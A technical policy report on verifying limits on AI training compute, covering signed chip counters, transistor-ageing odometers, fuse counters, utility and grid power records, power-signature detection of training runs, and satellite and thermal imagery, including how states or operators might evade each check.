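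NVIDIA's chips since the A100 generation can already produce an attestation report, a signed record that helps a customer confirm that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware (its built-in control software). A signed usage counter would extend this to the chip's past use.

A valid signature proves which chip a number came from, but not that the chip counted correctly. If firmware does the counting, anyone who can install altered firmware can make the chip undercount. The chip's designer normally controls the keys that authorize new firmware. China would therefore have to trust that NVIDIA hadn't given American companies firmware that undercounts, and the United States would have to trust Huawei in the same way about its chips in Chinese data centers. Either government might be able to order its company to supply such firmware.

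The two sides could examine the firmware code together, check that every chip runs the agreed version, and take randomly chosen chips to a laboratory for study. These measures would make cheating harder, but a flaw hidden in the circuits wouldn't appear in the code. Someone who stole the manufacturer's signing keys might also be able to forge readings without touching a chip.

Manufacturers could also hold copies of the readings. Shilov's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* describes an optional NVIDIA service that monitors chips remotely, including their power use and temperature. If NVIDIA stored the history on its own servers, an operator couldn't rewrite it later. An agreement would have to make the service compulsory, and the other side would still have to trust NVIDIA.

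Even a trustworthy count of every operation wouldn't show whether an operator had trained a model, or which one, because permitted work adds to the same total. A low enough total could rule out a forbidden run, but few busy sites would have a total that low, because a run at the draft treaty's ceiling needs only a small share of a large site's capacity.

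## Chip ageing and on-chip odometers

A chip's transistors slow slightly with use, and no software command can restore them. Keane and Kim pointed out in *Transistor Aging* (2011) that a processor, unlike a car, has no gauge to show how worn it is. Engineers can add a small circuit, called an odometer, that measures how much the transistors have slowed. An inspector might use it to check whether an operator had worked its chips harder than declared.

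### Three kinds of wear

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate, a terminal behind a thin insulating layer, passes a threshold. In bias temperature instability (BTI), voltage across the insulator gradually leaves charge trapped in and around it, which shifts the threshold and makes the transistor switch more slowly. This can happen whenever the chip has power, even if it is doing no useful work.

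Hot-carrier injection (HCI) happens mainly when transistors switch. Strong electric fields speed up some electrons so much that they damage the insulator or lodge in it, which also shifts the threshold. Electromigration affects the wiring. Current pushes metal atoms along a wire, which thins the wire and can eventually break it.

The threshold shift from BTI usually follows a power law:

shift = A × t^n

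Here t is the time in use, A depends on the temperature, the voltage and the chip's design, and n is around 0.2. Because n is so small, most of the shift comes early. A new chip's first three days of use cause a third of the shift it will have after two years. After 24 months of use, another three months increase the shift by only about 2.4% ((27/24)^0.2 ≈ 1.024). On the same chip, a 29-day training run adds about 0.8% and a two-day run about 0.05%.

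IBM collected some of the best evidence for this law outside the laboratory. *A Built-In BTI Monitor for Long-Term Data Collection in IBM Microprocessors* (Lu and Jenkins, 2012) describes odometers in IBM's z196 servers that sent time-stamped readings to a central database every week. Over 500 days, a circuit in one customer's machine slowed along a power law with n = 0.174, close to the theoretical value of 0.16. Other values would have fitted almost as well, because factory testing had already aged the chips by an unknown amount.

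A second customer's machine, which ran about 13 degrees cooler and at a voltage about 80 millivolts lower, aged more slowly. An odometer therefore measures the combined effect of time, heat and voltage, so a month of training in a well-cooled hall could leave less wear than a month of customer queries in a hot one.

### Rest and heat undo some of the wear

Transistors partly recover from ageing when the voltage is off. In *A Ring-Oscillator-Based Degradation Monitor Concept with Tamper Detection Capability*, Diaz-Fortuny, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues stressed circuits on a test chip for 3,000 seconds at 2.4 volts, compared with the normal 0.9 volts. After 36 hours at room temperature, 81% to 89% of the resulting slowdown remained. Twelve hours at 200°C reduced it to between 22% and 25%, and longer heating that ended with 72 hours at 300°C left 3% to 10%.

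Baking thousands of AI chips would be difficult, because the solder on their boards melts well below 300°C and even 200°C is far hotter than server parts are built for. Switching the chips off before a visit is much easier. If a pause removed even 1% of the shift, it would hide the 0.8% from a 29-day run. Wear from years of normal use may fade less than wear from 50 minutes at 2.4 volts, but the inspector would still have to allow for the fading, perhaps by having every chip run the same load for a day before the reading.

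### How an odometer works

The usual sensor is a ring oscillator, an odd number of inverters connected in a loop. An inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so with an odd number of them the signal never settles. It circulates at a frequency of

f = 1 ÷ (2 × number of inverters × delay of each inverter)

As the transistors slow, the delay grows and the frequency falls, but the supply voltage affects the frequency much more than ageing does. In Lu and Jenkins' tests, a 10-millivolt change shifted the frequency by about 1%, as much as years of further wear on a used chip.

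An odometer has two matching oscillators side by side. The stressed one stays on whenever the chip has power, while the reference one stays off except during measurements. Both are at the same voltage and temperature during a measurement, so comparing them removes most of the disturbance from those two sources. In IBM's servers, repeated readings of a single oscillator varied by about 0.6%, but the ratio of the two oscillators' readings varied by only 0.015%.

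*Silicon odometer* (2007) introduced a finer comparison based on the beat frequency, which is the rate at which two slightly different frequencies drift out of step and back again. This rate equals the difference between them. Suppose the reference runs at 1,000 MHz and the stressed oscillator at 990 MHz. They come back into step once every 100 reference cycles. If the stressed oscillator slows by another 0.1 MHz, they do so every 99 cycles. A simple digital circuit can detect this change of one part in ten thousand because it moves the count by a whole cycle. A test chip made with 130-nanometer technology measured delays 50 times more finely than earlier methods.

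A later design, *An All-In-One Silicon Odometer for Separately Monitoring HCI, BTI, and TDDB*, has two stressed oscillators. One undergoes both BTI and HCI and the other only BTI, so the difference between them shows the wear from switching. This could help an inspector tell a chip that was working from one that was only left on. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues propose a similar design and add a second set of oscillators that the manufacturer deliberately wears out before sale. Baking the chip would reverse far more of the wear in this second set than ordinary rest could, which would reveal the tampering. The researchers concede that the two kinds of wear may not yet differ enough for accurate estimates of a chip's history.

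The reference oscillator is a weak point in all these designs if the operator can switch it on. It is nearly new, so it ages quickly. By the power law, running it for five minutes would give it almost 9% of the shift that the stressed oscillator built up in two years, which would make the chip look less used. Some of that shift would fade, but before any of it does, it is about ten times what a 29-day run adds. The hardware would have to prevent any software from running the reference for longer than a measurement takes.

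### Sensors for recycled chips

Much of the research on these sensors is meant to catch dealers who take chips from old circuit boards and sell them as new. Detecting these used chips is easier than the inspector's task because the first days of use leave so much wear.

In *Design of On-Chip Lightweight Sensors for Effective Detection of Recycled ICs*, Zhang and Tehranipoor (2014) tested a sensor with two oscillators on 90-nanometer chips. According to Shakya, Guin and colleagues (2015) in *Performance Optimization for On-Chip Sensors to Detect Recycled ICs*, that sensor could recognize a recycled chip only after at least a month of use, while a later design needed only three days. They simulated 1,000 chips with the later sensor after ten hours of use. With one pair of oscillators per chip and a cutoff that accepted 99.9% of new chips, 78% of the used chips passed as new. With ten pairs,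 from which the manufacturer chose the best for each chip, none passed. In another simulation, reported in *Schmitt-Trigger-based Recycling Sensor and Robust and High-Quality PUFs for Counterfeit IC Detection* (2015), a sensor detected one day of use reliably and 15 minutes of use with an error below 5%.

Some methods can detect past use in chips that have no special sensor. *Systematic Unsupervised Recycled Field-Programmable Gate Array Detection* (2022) describes one for FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The method compares neighboring oscillators on the same chip, which start out with similar frequencies but wear unevenly. In measurements on 35 commercial FPGAs, it distinguished used chips from new ones, except for chips that had been used only very briefly.

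*Silicon Dating* (Williams, Lind and colleagues, 2020) uses a chip's memory instead. Each memory cell tends to start up as either a 0 or a 1, and holding one value for a long time makes a cell more likely to start up with the opposite one. The researchers ran five programs on microcontrollers for 156 hours at high voltage and temperature, which they calculated was equivalent to about five years of normal use. From these measurements they simulated 1,000 new and 1,000 used chips. They correctly classified 84.1% of them as new or used, or 92.0% when they knew which program the chips had run. More than 60% of the five-year change came in the first 4.6 months, and the power law with n = 0.2 also gives 60%.

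*Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) reports both error rates below 1 in 10,000 after only nine days of ageing, achieved by relying on the most sensitive memory cells. Williams and colleagues note that methods of this kind need a record of each chip made when it was new. Their method needs no such record, but it was only 64% to 70% accurate when a program filled the memory with text, whose 0s and 1s are more evenly balanced. The memory inside an AI chip holds constantly changing numbers, so it may be closer to the text case.

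None of these experiments used an AI chip. Most of the circuits were made with older technology, from 28 to 130 nanometers, while NVIDIA's A100 uses 7-nanometer technology and its successors use finer ones. The nearest comparison is a 144-day study of oscillators on a 7-nanometer chip, which Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues (2024) cite in *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor*. An inspector would need measurements of A and n for each type of AI chip before relying on the formula.

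Recycling sensors would suit chips that should never have run, such as new spares in a storeroom, because a few days of wear on them would be hard to explain. The sensors are much less useful for old chips that have been switched off under an agreement. A 140-hour run on a chip with two years of use adds only about 0.16% to the shift, and a digital hour meter would show the run far more clearly.

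### One-time-programmable counters

Zhang and Tehranipoor also proposed a second sensor, which records a chip's hours of use in antifuses, tiny links that a pulse of voltage makes permanently conductive. It can detect even very short use. The record doesn't depend on the chip's temperature or fade while the chip is off, and every hour of use counts equally.

O'Gara and colleagues think that burning fuses one by one is practical only for low counts that rarely increase, because the number of fuses is limited. Fuses might still be able to count arithmetic if each one represented a large amount, such as 10^20 FLOP. An H100 at 40% utilization takes about three days to perform that much, so it would burn about 126 fuses a year.

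Between fuse burns, the chip has to keep the partial count somewhere else, and an operator could try to erase it by cutting the power just before the next burn. For counters in flash memory, O'Gara and colleagues suggest rounding the total up at every restart. The same rule would work for fuses, although it would count FLOP that honest operators hadn't used. Like signed counters, fuses would require new chips.

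### What averaging can recover

Inspectors could measure thousands of chips, which would help them detect very small changes. Lanzieri and colleagues studied 298 FPGAs that had been in use for seven years at the European XFEL, a particle accelerator in Germany. During two maintenance shutdowns six months apart, they measured 100 oscillators on each chip 100 times. The typical slowdown was 0.05%, but the median reading fell on every chip that stayed in place.

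Chips monitored continuously for 280 days slowed by a median of 0.064%. Under the power law with n = 0.2, such a small change late in a seven-year life implies that the chips had slowed by about 3% in total. This fits Lu and Jenkins's normal expectation of a few percent over five to ten years.

Suppose 10,000 AI chips have slowed by 2% after two years. The operator is supposed to keep them switched off but uses them for a forbidden run. A 29-day run slows them by another 0.016%, and a two-day run by 0.001%. If the odometers are as precise as IBM's, the random error in the change between two readings is about 0.021%, so readings from a single chip aren't useful. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of chips, and for 10,000 chips it is about 0.0002%. Even the slowdown from the two-day run would be about five times that error.

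Averaging does not remove errors that all the chips share. The inspector has to subtract the wear that permitted use would have caused, and the amount depends on n. With n = 0.2, three months of permitted use add 2.4% to the shift, but with n = 0.16 they add 1.9%. The difference is more than half of what a 29-day run adds and about nine times what a two-day run adds. A hot summer, a firmware update that changes the voltage, or a few days' rest before the visit would also affect every chip. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of ways to make chips last longer, warns that such sensors need periodic recalibration to confirm that ageing alone caused a change in frequency.

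A comparison group would remove some of these errors. Inspectors could seal a few hundred chips at the site, let them do only verified work, and compare their wear with that of the other chips. They might not have to read every chip. In a simulation, *Detection of fraudulently recycled integrated circuits* found that a random sample of 130 was enough to identify a recycled batch at the 1% significance level. But the simulation compared new chips with used ones, and distinguishing two groups of used chips would take a far larger sample.

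This approach works best for the use that Baker and colleagues want to oversee, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months. A shorter run could easily go undetected because of the shared errors.

### Busy chips wear out anyway

The calculation above assumed that the chips should have been off. At a busy site, a forbidden run mostly replaces other work, so it may add no wear. The location of wear on a chip depends partly on what the chip was doing. At the XFEL, wear was worst around the circuits that handled memory traffic and calculations. But training and inference use largely the same parts of an AI chip, so even a detailed map of the wear would probably not distinguish them.

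An odometer also doesn't record when a chip aged. Two readings show only how much it aged between visits. Weekly reports like IBM's would supply the dates, but inspectors would then be relying more on a remote log than on the wear itself.

Swapped chips are easier to detect if inspectors have an earlier reading. One of the XFEL boards was replaced between the two shutdowns, and the new board's oscillators differed from the old board's by 11.24%, more than 200 times the typical change from ageing. But if an operator put the original chips back before the visit, as it might with drives, they would show only slightly less wear than expected, which is as hard to measure as slightly more.

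Wear is useful as evidence mainly because it takes so much effort to reverse. Williams and colleagues estimate that cancelling five years of memory wear would take seven days per chip, even for someone who could raise the chip's voltage freely. On a microcontroller that doesn't allow this, it would take about 2.8 years at 85°C. They expect this effort to deter most counterfeiters but not a determined attacker with enough resources. A state hiding a training run might have those resources, but it would have little reason to use them if it could attribute the wear to customers' queries.

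## Electricity meters and grid operator records

A large training run uses enough electricity to appear in the records of the utility, which measures what a site draws in order to bill for it, and of the grid operator, which has to match that demand with generation. Unlike logs, counters and worn transistors, these records are usually outside the data center operator's control, but the most detailed ones disappear within days.

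### Who measures the power

A data center's operator measures its power use at many points, from the incoming supply to individual racks. These readings can be very detailed, but the data center's operator stores them and can delete them.

The utility has its own meter where the site connects to the grid. Parshall (2026) reports in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that about 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters that record use every 15 minutes or every hour. Meters for large customers are typically accurate to within 0.1% or 0.2%. Utilities also have instruments in their substations, mainly to cut the power when a fault occurs.

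To bill and pay market participants correctly, the grid or market operator keeps settlement data on how much electricity each one supplied or used in each interval. The intervals range from five minutes to an hour in American markets and last half an hour in Great Britain. A data center that buys through a supplier may appear only as part of the supplier's total.

The fastest instruments are phasor measurement units and fault recorders. Phasor measurement units typically report voltage and current 30 or 60 times a second, and fault recorders capture more detail around a disturbance. Utilities install them at important substations, so a given data center may not have one nearby.

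### How long the records last

The US federal rules in eCFR's *Preservation of Records of Public Utilities and Licensees* require utilities to keep demand-meter records for at least one year, and substation logs, system operators' daily logs and power plants' load curves for at least three. A utility that loses a record before its period ends must tell the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission within 90 days of discovering the loss. Anything a utility uses in place of the listed "record cards" must be kept as long, so the rules presumably cover digital readings. They don't bind most city-owned and cooperative utilities.

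Great Britain's Balancing and Settlement Code has long required companies to keep settlement data for 40 months, and to keep it immediately retrievable for the first 28. An EU directive requires electricity suppliers to keep data on their wholesale transactions for at least five years. Those data show what a supplier traded, but not what an individual customer used.

In China, two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run almost all of the network, and smart meters at large customers typically take a reading every 15 minutes. Parshall cites a 2026 report of a Chinese power company using data analysis to catch electricity thieves, so these companies evidently study their readings closely. Little clear public information exists about how long they must keep the readings, and an agreement would have to set its own period.

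| Record | Holder | Typical detail | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site's own meters | Operator | Seconds to minutes | Operator decides |
| Utility's meter | Utility | 15 minutes to an hour | 1 year (US federal rule) |
| Substation and system logs | Utility or grid operator | Varies | 3 years (US federal rule) |
| Settlement data | Grid or market operator | 5 minutes to an hour | 40 months (Great Britain) |
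| Fast grid sensors | Utility or grid operator | 30 or more readings a second | 10 days (North American standard, selected substations) |

Keeping records for one year is just long enough for inspectors who come once a year, but the ten days for fast data is far too short. With regular yearly visits, inspectors would have about an 11% chance of arriving while fast data from a 29-day run still existed, and about a 3% chance for a two-day run.

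### A 97 GWh run at a 900 MW site

Parshall estimates that an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kW in practice, before cooling. Suppose that cooling and other losses bring the total to 1.4 kW. A run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes 100,000 of these chips 29 days, then uses

100,000 × 1.4 kW × 696 hours ≈ 97 GWh

A 900 MW site running at 80% capacity uses about 6,300 GWh a year, so the run accounts for about 1.5% of the annual total. A hot summer or a late delivery of new servers could easily change the total by that much.

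The run is easier to see in finer data. It draws 140 MW, about 19% of the site's average load of 720 MW. If the run was added to the site's other work, readings taken every 15 minutes would show the load jump when it began and fall 29 days later. If the operator moved chips from other work to the run, the change would be less obvious. An inspector might still notice that demand no longer fell at night, when fewer people send queries, but many operators run other jobs during those hours anyway.

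Smaller and more efficient runs are harder to find. A run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP needs about 1 GWh on H100s, which this site uses in 80 minutes. A 0.2% error in the site's annual total would be about 13 times that amount. On Rubin chips, even the 10^26 FLOP run would use only about 43 GWh, assuming the 2.5 kW per chip that NVIDIA's figures imply for a whole site.

Energy use is also an unreliable guide to the amount of computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power measurements alone only weakly limit how much computation an operator can hide, because the operator can change how much energy each operation takes.

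### Why training makes the power swing

The pattern of power use within each second may reveal more than the total. In each training step, the chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power before starting the next step together. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), the same change in power appears at the racks, the substation and the grid connection because the chips work in lockstep.

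Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled these power swings and found they could set off oscillations across a wide area of the grid. In their model, each cycle lasts about a second. The chips calculate for 55% to 80% of the cycle, and their power falls by about 30% while they synchronize. With 100,000 chips at 1 kW each, power would swing by roughly 30 MW every second.

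*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) explains that inference usually causes smaller power swings than training because fewer servers work in step. It also describes training loads with a second, faster oscillation of 5 to 30 Hz during the calculating phase. A sensor that reports 30 times a second can't properly measure oscillations above 15 Hz, so it would miss much of that range.

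Grid operators have treated the swings as a safety problem. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, published a paper on the risks of large loads in July 2025 and issued an alert about them in September. E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* reported that NERC called the rapid power changes of AI training a "critical" risk, and that a large data center's demand may fall by 300 MW in moments and return just as suddenly.

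NERC issued its most serious type of alert in May 2026, after significant oscillations and several sudden losses of load. In some of these events, more than 1,000 MW of computing load disappeared within seconds (Cuthrell, 2026, *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*). Such drops aren't necessarily evidence of training, because any data center may switch to backup power when the grid voltage dips.

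NERC's alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) could produce records useful to inspectors. NERC asks transmission companies to install recorders at computing sites, with continuous recording at lower resolution and more detail during disturbances. It also asks grid planners to find out what each site is for, such as training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, and to review any major change of use. Inspectors could then compare what an operator tells them with what it told its grid planner. But the actions are not mandatory, and the alert leaves the retention period to be set site by site.

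### Finding the rhythm at the site's meter

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. In October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested detection at a whole site's meter. It used simulated power data because real measurements from whole facilities are proprietary.

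Training makes power use oscillate at a frequency that drifts as chips heat up or a slow machine delays the rest, so a search at one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Their program cuts each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency. It then looks for a strong oscillation whose frequency changes only slowly from piece to piece, which training produces. In their model of inference, queries start and finish irregularly, so no frequency stays strong for long.

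The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training recordings and raised a false alarm in 1% of recordings without a major training run. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A phasor measurement unit meets that requirement, but a 15-minute meter averages about 900 training steps into one number.

The researchers also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only large random changes in the amount of work per step worked. The best version hid 73% of five-minute recordings, but when the program combined the evidence over a full day, it caught 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In a small experiment, this disguise also increased the computation needed to train a model by 93%. Short runs are more likely to escape detection, because the program caught only 44% of these disguised runs within an hour and 75% within six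 hours. A run at the draft treaty's ceiling could be over by then.

Batteries or other energy storage may be a cheaper way to disguise a training run. Storage that discharges while the chips calculate and recharges while they synchronize would make the load look flat from outside without slowing the run. Operators also have a legitimate reason to install it, because fluctuating loads can strain the grid. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists ways to smooth the load in software, in the chips and in the racks, and mentions possible grid-connection limits on oscillating loads. Rules that protect the grid could therefore remove the signal that inspectors need. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a second meter between the storage and the chips, which would have to be inside the racks if the storage is.

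A rhythm in power use doesn't prove that a violation took place. Some large batches of inference and some non-AI programs produce a similar rhythm, and the power controller on an A100 chip produces its own slow oscillation. Training below the permitted ceiling also has the same rhythm as training above it.

### Recording the current to each chip

Measurements closer to the chip contain more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The optimizer step, which adjusts the weights, was the most recognizable part of training.

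A classifier of this kind needs examples of what it must detect, and a violator may invent a disguise that nobody has recorded. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a program that learns only the patterns of idle time and declared inference and flags everything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current and tried five ways of disguising training. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained training, including the disguised ones.

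Kimpson also tested the program as a continuous monitor, alternating training with declared inference. It detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector would therefore have to look for thousands of chips raising alarms at the same time, as a large training run should cause.

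The program depends on its reference recording of permitted work. An incomplete recording is easy to notice. When Kimpson left out idle time, the program was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. But if the operator secretly trains a model while making the recording, the program will treat training as normal. It can then miss later hidden training without raising alarms on declared work, so neither side's routine checks would reveal the problem.

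### What an archive would have to contain

These experiments analyze power readings as they are taken, but inspectors who come months later need an archive. Its size depends on where the meter is. A meter for the whole site that takes 20 readings a second, at 4 bytes each, produces about 2.5 GB a year. Anyone could keep that for decades, so there is no technical reason to delete such high-frequency data after ten days.

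Recording every chip would take much more storage. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million samples a second. At that rate and 2 bytes per sample, one chip would produce about 630 TB a year, and 100,000 chips about 63,000 PB. Keeping only one sample in 256, or about 39,000 a second, barely reduced their classifier's accuracy, but 100,000 chips would still produce about 250 PB a year.

Inspectors need the reference recording itself, preferably one they supervised, and at least some of the original current measurements. Analyzing the current on the spot and keeping only the alarms would save storage, but a program trained on a corrupt reference recording would raise no alarms, and the empty archive would look like proof of good behavior. Inspectors who later discovered the problem would have nothing to reanalyze.

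Short random recordings would be a workable compromise. Saving five seconds per chip at an unpredictable moment in each hour, at 39,000 samples a second, would require about 340 TB of storage a year for 100,000 chips. A four-hour run on 40,000 chips would still leave about 160,000 recordings. Inspectors would have to install and seal the probes before the run, and no one has shown that the method works across a large cluster.

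### Whether a utility is an independent witness

Utilities are good at finding stolen electricity. Parshall reports that cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, used about 9,000 devices to compare the power entering parts of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. A utility has no such reason to investigate a data center that pays its bills.

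Parshall's analysis assumes that the grid data are trustworthy. That is reasonable when a government is looking for a private violator, but much less so when the government is the violator. China's main grid companies belong to the state, and the US government owns some power suppliers and could put pressure on others. An inspector from a rival country would have little more reason to trust records from a utility that the inspected state controls than records from the data center's operator.

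A false meter reading has to agree with other records, because the power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it, apart from small losses. To hide an extra 140 MW, a forger would have to change the records of the data center, of the substation and lines that supply it, and of either power plants' output or other customers' use. This would require many people to cooperate if several companies hold the records, but a few people with database access might be enough if one state-owned company holds most of them. The forgery wouldn't be noticeable in national totals, because 97 GWh is about 0.001% of China's annual electricity use.

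Outsiders might detect some training without the utility's help. If the swings spread across the grid as Ko and Zhu's simulations suggest, a sensitive recorder plugged into an ordinary socket far from the site could pick them up. But tracing them to one data center would be difficult, and smoothing would remove them.

Meter readings would be more useful if the utility sent each day's data to the inspectorate, outside the country. A government that wanted to hide a training run would then have to falsify the readings from the first day of the run. The inspectorate could also install its own sealed meter at the data center's grid connection. Baker and colleagues favor separate sensors of this kind, partly because inspectors could add them to existing data centers, but note that the sensors still pose unsolved technical problems.

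### Power generated on site

A data center with its own generators can run chips on electricity that never passes through the utility's meter. It could start the generators only for the forbidden training run, so that the utility's readings would not rise during it.

Most generators leave other records. To produce 97 GWh, a gas plant running at 40% efficiency would burn about 23 million cubic meters of gas and emit nearly 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The pipeline company measures the gas it delivers, and the separate federal retention schedule for US gas companies also covers demand-meter records, according to eCFR. Emissions permits for large generators usually require the owner to record fuel use or operating hours. Diesel deliveries would be even harder to explain, since the same run would need almost 30 large tanker loads a day for 29 days.

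Parshall points out that an industrial site with its own power plant could also divert electricity that it normally sells or uses in production. This would lower its exports to the grid or its factory output, and other organizations often record both.

Fuel records for on-site generators are no more detailed than the utility's records and often much less so. A monthly fuel total might reveal that generators ran for 29 days when they should have been idle, but a two-day run could be explained as a backup test or a response to a power cut. If the site always makes its own electricity, the forbidden run is again only about 1.5% of the year's fuel. Solar panels need no fuel, and a nuclear plant refuels too rarely for its deliveries to show what happened in a particular month. A sealed meter on the cables into the server halls would avoid this problem by measuring the chips' power whatever its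 source.

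## Archived satellite and thermal images

The free archive of images from the American Landsat satellites goes back to 1972. A government that controls the local utility can alter the utility's meter readings, but it can't erase a picture from a foreign company's archive. The images are less secure if the inspected state has authority over the company that holds them. The United States can order the imaging companies it licenses to withhold pictures of an area, so a party checking American sites would do better to rely on European or Chinese satellites.

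The main problem is missing images. A satellite records a site for a few seconds as it passes, and an optical or thermal camera needs a clear sky. If no satellite took an image of the site during the training run, inspectors can't get one later.

### What the images show

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that an analyst can identify such features when each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less. Identifying the small fans on some cooling units requires pixels that cover less than 30 centimeters. A recent image this sharp costs hundreds to several thousand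 dollars.

The Federation considers optical images better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, which changes little on the outside. Images taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of servers will go. Images can also contradict a company's account. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

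Some optical images also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of operations at a large Chinese data center partly from colored smears on the cooling fans. Many satellite cameras record each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning blade appears as a colored smear. Water vapor above the cooling towers is another sign that a site is running.

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit, so they also work at night. Most are much less sharp than optical cameras.

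| System | Type | Detail | How often it can image a site | Archive begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vantor and Airbus satellites | Optical | 30–50 cm | About daily, if a customer orders it | Around 2000; 30 cm since 2014 |
| Planet's small satellites | Optical | 3 m | Almost daily | 2017 |
| Sentinel-2 | Optical | 10 m | Every 5 days | 2015 |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | Thermal | 100 m | Every 8 days | 2013; earlier Landsats since 1982 |
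| ECOSTRESS, on the space station | Thermal | 70 m | Every few days, at varying hours | 2018 |
| VIIRS weather sensors | Thermal | 375 m | At least twice a day | 2012 |
| HotSat-2 | Thermal | 3.5 m | If a customer orders it | 2026 |

The highest-resolution archives have the largest gaps because companies mainly photograph what customers order. Epoch AI has seven high-resolution images of Horinger, where construction began in October 2023. Epoch's timeline has no entry between June 11, 2025 and March 5, 2026, a gap long enough for almost three consecutive 90-day training runs. Other archives may contain images from those months, but an inspector couldn't rely on that.

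### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat, so its cooling equipment has to match its power supply. Epoch AI built a model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. An analyst identifies the type of unit, measures its size, counts its fans, and reads off how much heat it can remove. Then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

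total site power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the maximum power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

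One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow that converts to about 212 MW.

Few estimates are that close. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, a unit's true capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as a number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but the researchers had tuned the model partly on these cases. They expect its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

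Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Dividing a site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives a rough number of chips. An inspector can then calculate the most computation the site could have done without relying on the operator's records. At Horinger, only one building was running between June 2025 and early March 2026, with an estimated 42 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 19,000 H100s. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, it could have performed about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the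 true capacity was twice the estimate and 8-bit arithmetic doubled the speed, the total would still be only 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

Two of the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. Images alone are good evidence that this building didn't exceed that ceiling in any 90 days of that period. They can't show whether it stayed under the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which it could have reached in a day and a half.

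Epoch AI's catalog has grown a great deal since it covered 15% of leading AI chips, the figure that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage in September 2026 at 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, across 86 sites. The estimate for December 3 is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the older one, because the 15% is a share of chips, not computing capacity. Most of the cataloged sites are in the United States, and the catalog still lacks many sites below 100 MW.

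### Whether heat reveals the load

Cooling equipment shows a site's capacity, but an inspector wants to know how much of that capacity was in use. According to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026), the air leaving a data center's condensers is 14 to 25°F (8 to 14°C) warmer than its surroundings. A thermal camera can't detect the hot air itself. RIT's *Remote Technology Sees Through Ice, Snow and Hot Air* describes a team that planned to infer a power plant's output from the temperatures of the fan blades, motors and supports in its cooling towers. The Savannah River National Laboratory developed a model that uses the temperature of a cooling tower's exhaust air to calculate how much heat the tower removes, because suspected nuclear proliferators often use such towers.

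Thermal images can distinguish a running building from an idle one. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* describes a drone flight over a data center campus in Red Oak, Texas, with 52 MW units. In January 2026, one unit was already running, although an industry database listed it as under construction and due to start at the end of February. Two other units looked finished but weren't yet operating. SynMax sells these flights for $1,000 each, but a drone needs access to airspace, which a state hiding something would deny.

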